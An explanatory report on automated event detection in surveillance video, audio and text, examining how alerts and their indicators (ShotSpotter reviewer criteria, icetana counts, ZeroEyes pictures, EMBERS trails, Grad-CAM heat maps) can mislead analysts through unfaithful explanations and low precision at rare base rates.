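# Explanations and misplaced trust in automated event detection for video, audio and text surveillance

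## How event detectors raise alerts and give reasons for them

Automated event detection uses software to pick out the few moments in continuous video, audio or text that may call for a response, such as a gunshot, a drawn weapon, a fight or a written threat. Schools, hospitals, police forces and online platforms use it because they take in far more material than their staff can watch, hear or read. An event detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to score a stretch of video, audio or text for a given kind of event. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends a person an alert. The analyst is whoever must then decide whether to act on the alert, such as a vendor's reviewer, a control-room operator, a school official or a police officer.

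Many systems also show the analyst an indicator, a feature offered as the reason for the alert, such as an outlined part of the picture, a pitch pattern, a count, an hour of the night or a phrase. How much weight an indicator deserves depends on how the detector computed its score and on how rare the event is. The screen seldom shows either, so analysts can easily treat an indicator as evidence that the event took place without knowing how much weight it deserves.

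### From the camera to the response

The score a detector gives a ten-second clip from a school corridor camera depends on the labelled recordings used to train it. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) describes one research detector step by step, and much later work follows the same outline. The researchers gathered 1,900 surveillance videos, totalling 128 hours, from YouTube and LiveLeak. Half showed ordinary activity, and the other half contained 13 kinds of events, including fights, shootings, robberies and road accidents. They kept 290 videos for testing and trained the detector on the rest.

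The detector cut each video into 32 segments. An existing network turned every run of 16 frames into 4,096 numbers, called features, that summarise appearance and motion. A small neural network received only the average features of each segment and returned a score between 0 and 1. Training pushed the scores of event segments above those of ordinary segments, so a score of 0.8 means that the segment ranks high, not that the probability of a crime is 80%.

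At a threshold of 50%, the detector had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on normal test videos, compared with 27.2% for an earlier method that had learned only from normal footage. It missed a burglary in a dark scene, and it raised false alarms when insects flew in front of the lens and when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

Whoever installs a detector has to choose the threshold. According to *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025), a sensitive setting catches nearly all real events but raises many false alarms, while a stricter one reduces false alarms but misses more events. Audio detectors score short frames of sound, and software then joins successive frames above the threshold into one event. *Improving Post-Processing of Audio Event Detectors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives 0.5 as an example of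 such a threshold. Some systems use two thresholds, as in *Sound Event Detection of Weakly Labelled Data with CNN-Transformer* (2019), where a high threshold finds the event and a lower one extends it into neighbouring segments. The start and end times an analyst sees therefore depend partly on these settings.

Products differ in who reviews an alert. Education Week (2025) reported that at VOLT, a company whose software scans school video, a trained employee watches the flagged clip with a few seconds before and after it and decides whether to alert the school or the authorities. Customers of Omnilert, which sells a gun detector, can review alerts themselves or leave it to the company. A confirmed alert may lead to action within seconds, such as the police calls and locked doors mentioned in Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), a report on a Maryland school district. *Can AI make Northeast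 Ohio schools safer from gun violence?* (2024), by the Ohio radio station WYSU, describes a similar process at ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company. A person reviews the video when the software flags a gun, and a co-founder said police get a picture, a time stamp, a location and the type of weapon within three to five seconds of the gun coming into view. These are vendors' accounts of how the process should run, but they show that a wrong response can come from a high score for a harmless clip or from a mistake by the people who handled the alert.

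### What the training labels settle

An event detector signals what is happening, while face identification compares a face with stored images to determine who is present. A system can do either without the other. According to Conduit Street, the Omnilert software in Baltimore County's schools detects guns and does not use facial recognition.

Unsupervised anomaly detection works without labels. It builds a model of what is common in the footage and flags departures from it. An alert from such a system means that something is unusual for this place, such as a bicycle on a pedestrian path, but doesn't identify the event. The research literature uses "video anomaly detection" both for this approach and for detectors trained on labelled events, such as the one by Sultani and colleagues, which learned from labelled crimes. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues also object to the common practice of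 calling methods "unsupervised" when they train only on normal footage, because somebody had to sort out the normal footage first, which is a form of labelling.

Labels come in different grades. To mark the first and last frame of every fight in a hundred hours of video is slow and costly, so researchers often label each video as a whole: it contains an event somewhere, or it does not. This is weak supervision. The usual training method, multiple instance learning, treats a video as a bag of segments. Sultani and colleagues took the highest-scoring segment from an event video and the highest-scoring segment from an ordinary one, and penalised the network unless the first exceeded the second by a margin:

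penalty = max(0, 1 − top score in the event video + top score in the ordinary video)

Two further terms kept high scores rare within a video and made them change smoothly from one segment to the next. Training on sound has the same difficulty, which *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) calls the weak label problem. The trainer knows which sounds a recording contains but not when they occur.

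Weak labels matter for explanations because the network can reduce its training penalty by using anything that separates the two sets of videos. If most of the training videos of fights came from car parks at night, asphalt and lamplight would raise the score, and the detector could correctly flag a fight for reasons that have little to do with it. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes this as a frequent fault of current methods, which mix cues from the event with statistics of the scene and become unstable in new surroundings. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) notes another tendency, to favour events that are easy to detect over borderline ones.

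### The senses of "frequency" and "timing"

Two words turn up again and again as reasons for an alert, and each covers several unrelated measurements.

*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by staff of the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter, describes a muzzle blast as an impulse with power over a broad range of frequencies, from low pitch to high. Other sudden noises can resemble it, and the paper lists construction work as a source of false triggers. In city streets, echoes, obstacles and absorption turn a simple blast into a complicated signal by the time it reaches a microphone, so the pattern the analyst sees depends partly on the surrounding buildings.

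"Frequency" can also mean how often something occurs, such as visits to a place, calls to a number or matches with a list. People give such counts more weight than they should. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 0.0226% of innocent people, or some 226 in a city of a million, because an innocent person matches five attributes on average. An analyst who sees "15 matches" and applies the first probability will greatly underestimate how often innocent people are flagged. The calculations treat matches as independent and equally likely, and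 Pollanen argues that correlation between attributes worsens the problem.

In text, "frequency" may mean a word count, but counting violent words does not distinguish a threat from a warning about one. *SITO* (2026), which tested a commercial service that screens messages for harm, therefore paired harmful messages with harmless ones on the same topic, including warnings and accounts of past incidents.

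"Timing" also has several meanings. It can mean the onset of a sound, and researchers score detectors on how closely they place it; *Sound Event Detection with Boundary-Aware Optimization and Inference* (2026) allows a tolerance of 200 milliseconds. It can mean rhythm, such as the interval between gunshots. Calhoun and colleagues give 300 rounds a minute for semi-automatic fire and 450 to 950 for fully automatic weapons, or about 200 milliseconds between shots for the first and roughly 60 to 130 for the second. Timing can also mean order, such as whether people run before or after a bang. In video, it may mean motion, the change from one frame to the next. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of defence research, shows live highlights for an explosion detector. They mark the origin of the blast and parts of the debris front as relevant for their movement, and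 other debris as relevant for its appearance.

Acoustic detectors can also use differences in arrival time between sensors. Sound reaches a near microphone before a far one, and each difference places the source somewhere along a curve on the map. The sound began where the curves cross. In live-fire tests in Pittsburgh, Calhoun and colleagues found that this method located 96% of shots to within 15 metres when six or more sensors took part. The company behind the system did the measuring, but it published the recordings so that others could repeat the work. The method estimates where and when a sound began, and Calhoun and colleagues state that it does not identify a shooter. Agreement among sensors on a location also doesn't show that the sound was a gunshot, because they would agree just as well on the location of a firework.

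Last, "timing" may mean the hour of day. An unusual hour can be a fair reason to look, since some events are more common at night. The hour can also mislead a detector, because the same street looks different at noon and at midnight. Sultani and colleagues attribute the high false alarm rates of earlier methods that learned "normal" from the opening minutes of a video to such changes.

An alert that cites "frequency and timing" could be based on the pitch pattern and rhythm of gunfire, or on the number of visits and when they happened. The analyst needs to know which was measured before judging whether it supports the alert.

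### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even when the measurement is clear, the score may not have depended on it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A faithful explanation identifies what the score depended on. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. They call an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful perhaps the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending and wrongly assumes that it depended on the reason attached to it.

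People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they cannot tell by looking whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to intervene on the model, for example by erasing the highlighted part of the input and measuring how much the score changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests are all proxies that rest on different assumptions, because no one can observe the model's decision process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

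An explanation can help analysts make better decisions even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a text classifier highlights random meaningful words whenever it is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. This benefit depends on a coincidence between how the highlights look and whether the classifier is right. If new material breaks that link, the highlights look as good as before and users get no warning.

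Written reasons carry a greater risk of the same kind, because fluent sentences are convincing. Some recent video systems pair a model that describes images in words with a language model that judges the description. Song, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection*, grant that this improves on a score alone. But they object that a phrase such as "an old man in a white shirt" does not identify anyone when several men fit it, and that the analyst cannot check the sentence unless it is linked to a region of the picture. Such a link would let the analyst check the description, but it would not show whether the score depended on the man in the shirt.

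Faithfulness is also separate from whether the alert is true.

An explanation can be faithful even when the alert is false. For example, a detector might flag a street scene as a disturbance and highlight a crowd that has suddenly formed to watch a relay race. The explanation is faithful because erasing the crowd makes the score drop sharply, but there is no disturbance.

An alert can be correct even when its explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what the detector relied on. Suppose a man in a lobby holds a pistol and bystanders run. The alert gives the reason "handgun in right hand", which is true of the scene. But the detector's score depended mainly on the running, and would hardly change if the pistol were erased from the footage.

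In the second case, the response is correct and the fault stays hidden. The same detector might well give a low score to a man standing with a pistol in an empty lobby, but a school that has read "handgun in right hand" on a true alert has reason to expect a high one. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct even when the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

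### Verifying an alert and validating a detector

Verifying an alert means finding out from evidence whether the event happened. A reviewer might watch the seconds before and after a flagged clip, or an officer might look for shell casings after a gunshot alert. Validating a detector means measuring its error rates on known cases, under the conditions in which people will use it. Verifying even a thousand alerts does not validate a detector, because those alerts leave out the events it missed.

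*SITO* tested one release of a commercial text-safety service, whose documentation gave no figure for false positives, on 2,332 synthetic messages in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. On English text, the service flagged 84.9% to 94.1% of harmful messages, depending on the category, and 0% to 4.3% of harmless ones. In repeated runs, the decision changed in 3.2% of cases. Because the messages were synthetic, these rates may not hold for real users, and the paper advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic.

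That advice applies at least as strongly to cameras. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues report that a video detector trained in one setting often fails in another, so a city might have to calibrate it for each camera. They add that the dominant research measures do not account for the choice of threshold or the effects of false alarms, including alert fatigue. A good benchmark score therefore does not tell an analyst the detector's precision, the share of alerts that correspond to real events, which is the figure the analyst most needs.

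### Why rare events make most alerts false

Precision depends heavily on how rare the event is. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed values and does not measure any named product. Only the number of cameras corresponds to a real figure, the 7,000 cameras that Baltimore County planned for across its school campuses, according to Conduit Street.

Suppose that a detector scores the video from 7,000 cameras in separate ten-second clips, eight hours a day.

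| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Clips per camera per day (8 hours ÷ 10 seconds) | 2,880 |
| Clips per day from 7,000 cameras | 20.16 million |
| False alerts per day, at one per million clips | about 20 |
| False alerts in 180 school days | about 3,600 |
| Real guns in that time (assumed, and detected) | 1 |
| Precision | about 0.03% |

One false alarm per million clips is a generous assumption. Sultani and colleagues reported a rate of 1.9% for their 2018 research model, which is far higher even allowing for differences in footage and counting method. Real false alarms would also come in clusters, because the same umbrella passes several cameras, but neither point changes the conclusion much.

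Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general rule. His subject is the prediction of violence by defendants awaiting trial, but the algebra is the same for any flag. Let π be the base rate, here the share of clips that show a gun, and let LR be the likelihood ratio, the chance of a flag on a real event divided by the chance of a flag on a harmless one. Then:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

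In the school example, π is one in 3.6 billion and LR is one million. For half of the alerts to be real, LR would have to reach 3.6 billion, or one false alert in the whole school year. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores cannot improve precision if their order stays the same, because every clip above the threshold remains above it. For example, displaying a score of 0.8 as "97% confidence" does not change precision.

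The detector is still useful. It cuts 56,000 hours of video a day to about 20 clips, a little over three minutes of footage, which a person can watch. But an alert alone can't be treated as a finding, because only one of roughly 3,600 is real. The reviewer who has to spot it has spent months rejecting the others, so fatigue and habit make dismissing it more likely, while the fear of missing a gun makes confirming false alerts more likely. Even if reviewers confirm the real gun and correctly reject 99% of the false alerts, about 36 false alerts still reach the school or the police, and fewer than 3% of the confirmed alerts are real.

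An indicator on the screen improves these odds only if it appears in a larger share of real gun alerts than of false alerts. Suppose the system highlights a dark object at hip height in 90% of real alerts. If it does the same in 90% of false alerts, the odds remain about one in 3,600, however persuasive the picture. If it does so in only one false alert in a thousand, the chance of a real gun rises to about 20%. Someone has to count how often the highlight appears in false alerts from the cameras in use to know which case applies.

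## What deployed systems show the people who review alerts

Few of the instructions that vendors write for alert reviewers are public. One exception is a 19-page operations document for ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection service whose vendor is now called SoundThinking. David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the company's review centres, wrote it in 2021 to explain how to decide whether a recorded bang came from a gun. The company defended the document in court as a trade secret for more than a year. The Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* describes the main criteria.

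### From the sensor to the patrol car

ShotSpotter's street microphones react to any loud, sudden sound. According to SoundThinking's template for its forensic reports (2023), the sensors send their measurements to a server, which tries to locate and classify the sound. If the server classifies it as possible gunfire, a reviewer at the company's Incident Review Center either publishes it to the customer's screen or dismisses it.

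The reviewer works from a short recording. According to SoundThinking's *There are multiple technology and policy protections in place*, at least three sensors must have detected the same sound, and the clip includes the second before and the second after the suspected gunfire to establish the level of background noise. The City of San Francisco (2021) says reviewers listen to the audio and look at its waveform, a graph of the sound over time. In a letter to four members of Congress, SoundThinking (2024) adds that they compare other data with the typical pattern of gunfire. A clip this short leaves out context that a person on the street would use, such as the previous ten minutes of fireworks.

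Responding officers receive the conclusion and some of the evidence. ShotSpotter (2019) lists the contents of an alert as a location, the number of rounds, the audio and labels such as "multiple shooters" or "automatic weapons". Reviewers can add details of this kind themselves, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*. The City of Cleveland's police order *Gunshot Detection System* describes an app that shows officers live alerts and those from the past seven days. Officers can therefore replay the sound, but the listed contents of an alert don't include the reviewer's reasons or degree of doubt.

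### The criteria for calling a sound gunfire

Valdez asked reviewers to consider the cadence of the bangs and the shape of the waveform, which for gunfire should resemble "a sideways Christmas tree". Another factor was "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". The first two describe the recording and the third describes the reviewer's confidence, so none of them explains how the algorithm reached its classification. A reviewer who applies them gives a second opinion on the sound, so the benefit depends on how well each criterion separates gunfire from other noises.

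Cadence, the rhythm of the bangs, doesn't help with a single shot, and tools with a steady rhythm can imitate it. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) lists jackhammers, nail guns and hammer strikes among the noises that people and machines can mistake for gunfire. Max heads the forensic science division of a public defender's office and writes as an opponent of ShotSpotter evidence, but the company's documents also list fireworks and backfiring cars as similar sounds.

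Echoes can make a single bang sound like a series of shots. Sound travels about 340 metres in a second, so an echo whose path is 68 metres longer than the direct one arrives 200 milliseconds after the bang, which is the interval Calhoun and colleagues give for semi-automatic fire. In *Amici Curiae Brief of the Pennsylvania Innocence Project*, a court filing on behalf of a defendant, Nandagopalan, Sanghvi and colleagues (2025) object that in a city it is hard to tell a series of bangs from one bang and its echoes. This affects both the decision to send an alert and the number of rounds it reports. A reviewer could catch the error by lining up recordings from several sensors, though this takes time. Two shots from the same spot reach every sensor with the same gap between them, whereas the gap between a bang and its echo differs from one sensor to the next.

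The Christmas tree is the waveform of a sound that starts abruptly and then fades. It is tallest near the start and narrows from there, like a tree lying on its side. Max cites recordings of a rifle and a handgun that show this spike and decay. But any impulsive sound starts abruptly and fades, so a firecracker can produce much the same shape. The waveform also adds little independent support to what the reviewer hears, because both come from the same recording and share any distortion in it.

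Certainty is even weaker evidence, since a reviewer can feel certain that a firework was a gunshot. Robert Maher, a specialist in gunshot acoustics at Montana State University who reviewed the document for the Associated Press, said that some recordings are obviously gunshots, while others are only a series of pings that a listener can talk himself into hearing as a gun. Certainty would be informative if someone had counted how often reviewers were right when they felt certain.

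Valdez also wrote that the audio is sometimes so compelling that it may override all other characteristics. This is partly reasonable, because a reviewer should not reject a distinctive recording over an untidy waveform. But it also means that a reviewer who mistakes another sound for gunfire can send the alert even when the cadence and shape are unconvincing. Evidence that does not depend on the recording, such as shell casings, witnesses or a wounded person, usually reaches the police only after the alert has gone out.

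### One minute and no "probable"

The company has committed to classifying sounds and alerting the police in less than a minute. According to Cincinnati's police manual, the reviewer's part takes "seconds". In a letter to Congress, the company credited fast alerts with helping shooting victims survive in several cities. But the short time also limits the reviewer to a first impression of a short clip. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist who specialises in voice recognition, told the Associated Press that people under such pressure are more likely to make mistakes.

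According to the document's section "Adopting a New York State of Mind", the New York Police Department had asked the company to avoid "probable gunfire" alerts and to classify every sound definitively as gunfire or not. Valdez wrote that this trains reviewers to be decisive and accurate, and that it is an attempt to keep from publishing doubtful alerts.

Without a middle label, a reviewer who thinks certain sounds are 60% likely to be gunfire must either dismiss them or publish them as gunfire. If the 60% is correct, dismissing them misses gunfire six times in ten, and publishing them is wrong four times in ten. Experts told the Associated Press that time pressure could push reviewers towards publishing. The demand for complete certainty pushes them towards dismissing, and only a count of errors could show which pressure is stronger. Either way, officers don't learn about the reviewer's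 doubt. They cannot tell a sound that the reviewer found obvious from one that the reviewer found difficult, although the difference might affect how they approach a person standing nearby.

Wrongly dismissed sounds are easier to overlook because no one is sent to the scene. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that sounds classified as harmless remain in a gunshot detection system's data portal and in rare instances include real gunfire. It advises investigators to search these recordings, especially when they know that someone fired a gun.

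Until June 2022, reviewers could also consider whether the algorithm had "high confidence" that a sound was a gunshot. The company then stopped showing them this rating, saying that it wanted to give priority to other elements that correlate more closely with accurate assessments by trained reviewers. Hiding the rating can make reviewers' judgments more independent, because a high rating may influence what they hear. Their judgments are still not fully independent, since they know that the server has already selected the sound. The change also removed the only reported criterion that came from the classifier. Reviewers cannot tell from the remaining criteria whether the classifier's score was high or borderline, or which part of the sound affected it.

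### What human review adds

The company regards its reviewers as a major reason for the system's accuracy. ShotSpotter (2021) lists the opening of the review centre in the early 2010s as one of two notable changes that significantly improved the system. SoundThinking describes the review of every machine-flagged event as an extra layer of verification. Tom Chittum, a vice president of the company, told the Associated Press that data from millions of reviewed incidents prove that human review adds "value, accuracy and consistency". Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, said at a hearing in 2013 that the machine sometimes gives false positives because it has no ear to listen with. The argument is plausible, since a person may recognise laughter or a helicopter in a clip that the classifier has misread.

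The company said in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the machine's classification more than 90% of the time, and that it invested in reviewers for the cases where they disagreed. A reviewer can change a classification from gunshot to another noise, or the reverse. In the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago prosecutors charged with murder, the algorithm classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to gunshot.

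How often reviewers overrule the machine does not show who was right. Suppose reviewers hear 1,000 sounds and overrule the machine on 100 of them. If they are right about 80 of those, they correct 80 errors and introduce 20, a net reduction of 60. If they are right about only 40, they add a net 20 errors. Reviewers and the machine may also have classified the same firework as a gunshot among the 900 sounds on which they agree. Reviewing millions of incidents does not solve this problem unless someone knows what made each sound.

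Some of the agreement may come from shared training. Ralph Clark, the company's chief executive, has said that human feedback improves the machine's classifications. Nandagopalan and colleagues point out that the company's own engineers say the true source of most field recordings in the training data is unknown and some labels are probably wrong. If the labels come from reviewers, the classifier can learn a mistake they make consistently, and its classifications will then match theirs.

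Max cites testimony from 2017 that reviewers received two to six weeks of mentoring on the job. In a reply to critics, SoundThinking describes a two-month certification that requires each reviewer to detect gunfire with 99% accuracy, so the programme may have grown since. If the certification test measures only how much gunfire a trainee recognises, someone who calls every sound gunfire will score 100%. To show how well reviewers judge real alerts, the test would also have to include fireworks and echoes from known sources and apply the usual time limit. Nandagopalan and colleagues say that the company has not publicly reported any test of its reviewers on sounds of known origin.

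Morrison objected to the same gap. In a 2022 study he conducted with six other researchers, a voice-recognition system alone identified voices better than every human listener. That study did not test gunshots, and Morrison said he did not know whether ShotSpotter's machine and reviewer together would outperform the machine alone. He said the company should do the validation needed to demonstrate that they do. That would mean collecting sounds of known origin through the deployed sensors, then scoring the machine's answers before and after review. Max would also measure whether a reviewer gives the same answer twice and whether different reviewers agree. An accuracy figure for the whole service cannot replace this comparison, because it does not separate the reviewers' contribution from the machine's.

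### Boxes and counts in video alerts

A control-room operator reviewing a video alert has an advantage over the gunshot reviewer, because the picture often shows what is happening. icetana AI (2026), a company whose software flags unusual behaviour on camera, has added a feature called Event Explainability. The operator opens an event, clicks on a question mark and reads a short reason for it, while a green box marks the relevant area. One of the company's examples is "10 people were in the scene. 25% more than this time last week." In others, the operator reads that there were three people, 50% more than at the same time last week, or that the system detected nobody there between 15:34 and 18:15 on the same day a week earlier.

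The operator can check today's number by counting the people on the screen, but the comparison is harder to judge. An increase of 25% here means ten people instead of eight, and 50% means three instead of two. If people arrived independently and an average of eight were present at that hour, there would be ten or more about 28% of the time. People often arrive in groups, which makes such swings more common. A single earlier week is also an unreliable baseline, since the day used for comparison may have been a holiday or had heavy rain.

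The operator also cannot tell whether the count caused the alert, because the sentence would read the same either way. If the software raises events by comparing counts, the sentence describes that calculation. If a neural network scores unusual movement and a separate step then finds a difference to put into words, the sentence can be true but unrelated to the score. The company promises faster responses and less of a "black box" feeling, but its announcement includes no measurements of either, or of how many false events operators recognise with the feature.

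Hoffman, Bussell and Brown, in *A Minimally Supervised Event Detection Method*, show how a system can display its actual calculation. Their method, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, first filters observations by adding up their alarms, with more weight for rare ones. In the simplest version, with alarms that are either on or off:

score = sum of (1 ÷ number of times the alarm occurs in the data), over all alarms present

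An alarm that occurs 200 times in the data adds 0.005 to an observation's score, and one that occurs 50 times adds 0.02. An observation with both alarms scores 0.025, and a screen could accurately show that the rarer alarm contributed 80% of it. A filter sets aside observations with low scores, an expert labels a sample of the rest, and a statistical model called a Bayesian network is trained on the labelled sample. Although this method is transparent, it still raised false alarms. In a test on 750 synthetic cases, 11 of the 37 it flagged as interesting were not.

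With gun detectors such as ZeroEyes, whose alerts include a picture and the type of weapon, the analyst judges an object rather than a departure from routine. Models that search single images for objects typically output a box, a label and a score together, so the box is part of the model's answer rather than an explanation of it. The box shows the analyst where to look, but not whether the score depended on the shape of a barrel, the position of a hand or the background. A still picture also leaves out the moments before and after. A folded umbrella may look like a rifle in one frame and open in the next, so the few seconds of extra video that VOLT's reviewers watch can reveal a mistake that a more precise box would not.

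### Tracing a forecast to its sources

An analyst reviewing a text alert can often read the words that triggered it. EMBERS, a research system funded by a US intelligence agency, was built around this advantage. From November 2012, it used tweets, news and other public data to issue forecasts of protests, disease outbreaks and other events in Latin America without human intervention. *User Interfaces for an Open Source Indicators Forecasting System* (Self, 2015) describes the screens on which analysts could ask why EMBERS had made a forecast.

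Each message in the system listed the earlier messages from which the software had derived it. The interface used these lists to trace a forecast back to the original tweets and articles. The full path could contain thousands of messages, too many to read, so the interface showed the analyst a diagram of the path and a display suited to the model that had made the forecast.

The simplest model looked for a trigger phrase that suggested a protest and a time expression that referred to the future. When it found both, it issued a forecast, and the interface highlighted the two phrases in the original text. These highlights were faithful because the model had used those phrases to make the forecast. A more complicated model started from a list of words about unrest, gathered the day's tweets that contained them, added other words that often appeared alongside those on the list, and repeated the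 search. Analysts saw word clouds from its first, middle and last rounds. A word cloud shows the vocabulary of a discussion without its sentences, but analysts could also open the tweets.

Self's worked example, about Venezuela in February 2015, shows why the sentences matter. The system forecast a violent protest from a tweet that contained the Spanish words for "protest" and "tomorrow". The full tweet told people not to protest, but to teach their children to wait in line and beg for food. It may have been sarcastic, but it did not clearly announce a protest. Retweets of the same message led to five forecasts for different parts of the country. On the summary page these looked like five separate warnings, and only the trail showed their common source.

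The imagined analyst in the example still concludes from the spread of the retweets that there was economic discontent across Venezuela. Protests over food shortages and the economy did take place in that period, so the general conclusion was reasonable, but one ambiguous tweet was not evidence of a protest on a given day. Similarly, a school official who sees a threat highlighted in a pupil's message would need to read the surrounding conversation, because the pupil may be quoting the threat to report it.

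Self built a prototype for a model that combined several kinds of data. Analysts could remove a source, such as Twitter, and see which forecasts remained. Researchers use this kind of deletion test to check whether explanations are faithful. With it, analysts can see whether a forecast depended on a source they distrust, which a highlighted phrase or a chart cannot show. The prototype covered one month of data and could remove only whole sources.

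Self judged the trail interface from demonstrations and users' feedback. The interface had 166 registered users after three years, but Self did not measure whether it helped them reject more false forecasts. These users had time to read the trail because EMBERS had to issue each forecast before the event. A reviewer with less than a minute to check a gunshot alert could make little use of a similar trail.

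### The indicators compared

The table sets out how far each indicator goes towards verifying an alert.

| Indicator shown | What it establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence of the bangs (ShotSpotter) | The recording contains sudden sounds at intervals typical of gunfire | Whether tools or echoes produced them |
| Waveform like a sideways tree (ShotSpotter) | The sound began abruptly and faded | Whether it came from a gun or another impulsive source |
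| Certainty in the reviewer's mind (ShotSpotter) | The reviewer has no remaining doubt | How often reviewers are wrong when they feel certain |
| Algorithm's confidence (ShotSpotter, hidden since June 2022) | How strongly the classifier favoured its answer | What in the sound it relied on, and how often it is right at that level |
| Round count or "multiple shooters" (ShotSpotter alerts to police) | How the system or the reviewer interpreted the recording | Whether echoes added rounds, and whether the sounds were shots at all |
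| Green box (icetana) | Where the software found unusual activity | Whether the activity is harmful |
| Count compared with last week (icetana) | Two detected counts differ | Whether the difference is ordinary variation, and whether it caused the alert |
| Picture with a weapon label (ZeroEyes) | What the camera recorded at one moment, and the type of weapon assigned to it | What came before and after, and what the score depended on |
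| Highlighted trigger phrase (EMBERS) | The words that caused the forecast | Negation, sarcasm and whether anyone planned a protest |
| Trail to the original messages (EMBERS) | Which messages contributed, and whether several forecasts share one source | Whether the messages are true |
| Forecasts rerun without a source (EMBERS prototype) | Whether a forecast depends on that source | Whether the source is reliable |

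## Tests of explanations for video detectors

A caption about a stolen bag explains a video alert only if the detector's score depended on the bag. Researchers can test this by altering the footage, the network or the accompanying text and measuring how the score or the explanation changes. These tests matter most for detectors trained on whole-video labels, because their scores can separate crime footage from ordinary footage without depending much on the crime.

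### How a detector can learn the background

Multiple instance learning compares only the highest-scoring segment of an event video with that of an ordinary video, and it doesn't require the segment from the event video to contain the event.

Suppose a robbery at a petrol station fills segments 20 to 23 of a 32-segment video. Early in training, the highest score in the video, 0.40, belongs to segment 5, which shows an empty counter. The top segment of an ordinary street video scores 0.35. The penalty is 1 − 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.95, and training reduces it by raising the score of the empty counter and lowering that of the street. The comparison does not include the robbery segments. If most robbery videos show counters and most ordinary videos show streets, a network that gives counters high scores will satisfy the rule nearly every time. Adding ordinary footage of petrol stations would help to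 correct this, because a high score for an empty counter in that footage would increase the penalty.

Test results may hide a detector's reliance on the location instead of the event. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen event frame scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary frame, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Researchers normally pool the frames of all test videos, and many of the ordinary frames come from other places than the event. A detector that scores petrol stations above streets will therefore rank a petrol station robbery above ordinary street frames without recognising the robbery. Comparing the robbery with the quiet minutes before it at the same counter would expose this weakness.

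According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026), Kun Liu and Huadong Ma's *Exploring Background-Bias for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2019) found that detectors used the background of a scene as a cue instead of the event itself. The result is older than many current detectors, so it does not show how strong the bias is in them. But many of them still learn from whole-video labels, so they can learn to rely on the background in the same way.

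### What a heat map computes

A good explanation would expose such a shortcut by highlighting the counter instead of the robber. The usual tool is a saliency map, and the best-known method for drawing one is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. It works in five steps:

1. Run the picture through the network. Keep the score for the class of interest, such as "weapon", and the output of the last convolutional layer. This output is a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern.
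2. For every cell of every map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture and colour it.

In short:

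heat at a cell = max(0, sum over all maps of weight × value at that cell)

In a simple example, two maps have four cells each. One responds to metal tubes and has the value 4 in the top right cell and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to strip lighting and has the value 3 in the bottom left cell and 1 elsewhere. Multiplying the maps by weights of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively and adding them gives a heat of 2.2 at the top right, 0.6 at the bottom left and 0.2 in the other two cells, so the viewer sees a bright patch over the tube.

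Feature maps in a real detector are not labelled, so a heatmap shows the viewer where a pattern was detected but not which pattern it was. A highlight over a man's hand could come from the shape of a pistol, the raised arm or the colour of a sleeve.

The grid is also coarse. A common type of network reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a pistol far from the camera may be smaller than one cell. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) notes that heat maps do not reliably separate a handgun or knife from ordinary belongings once software has shrunk the frame. The paper's system therefore cuts the frame into patches, picks the patch that best matches a text description of the suspected event, and draws the heat map for that patch alone.

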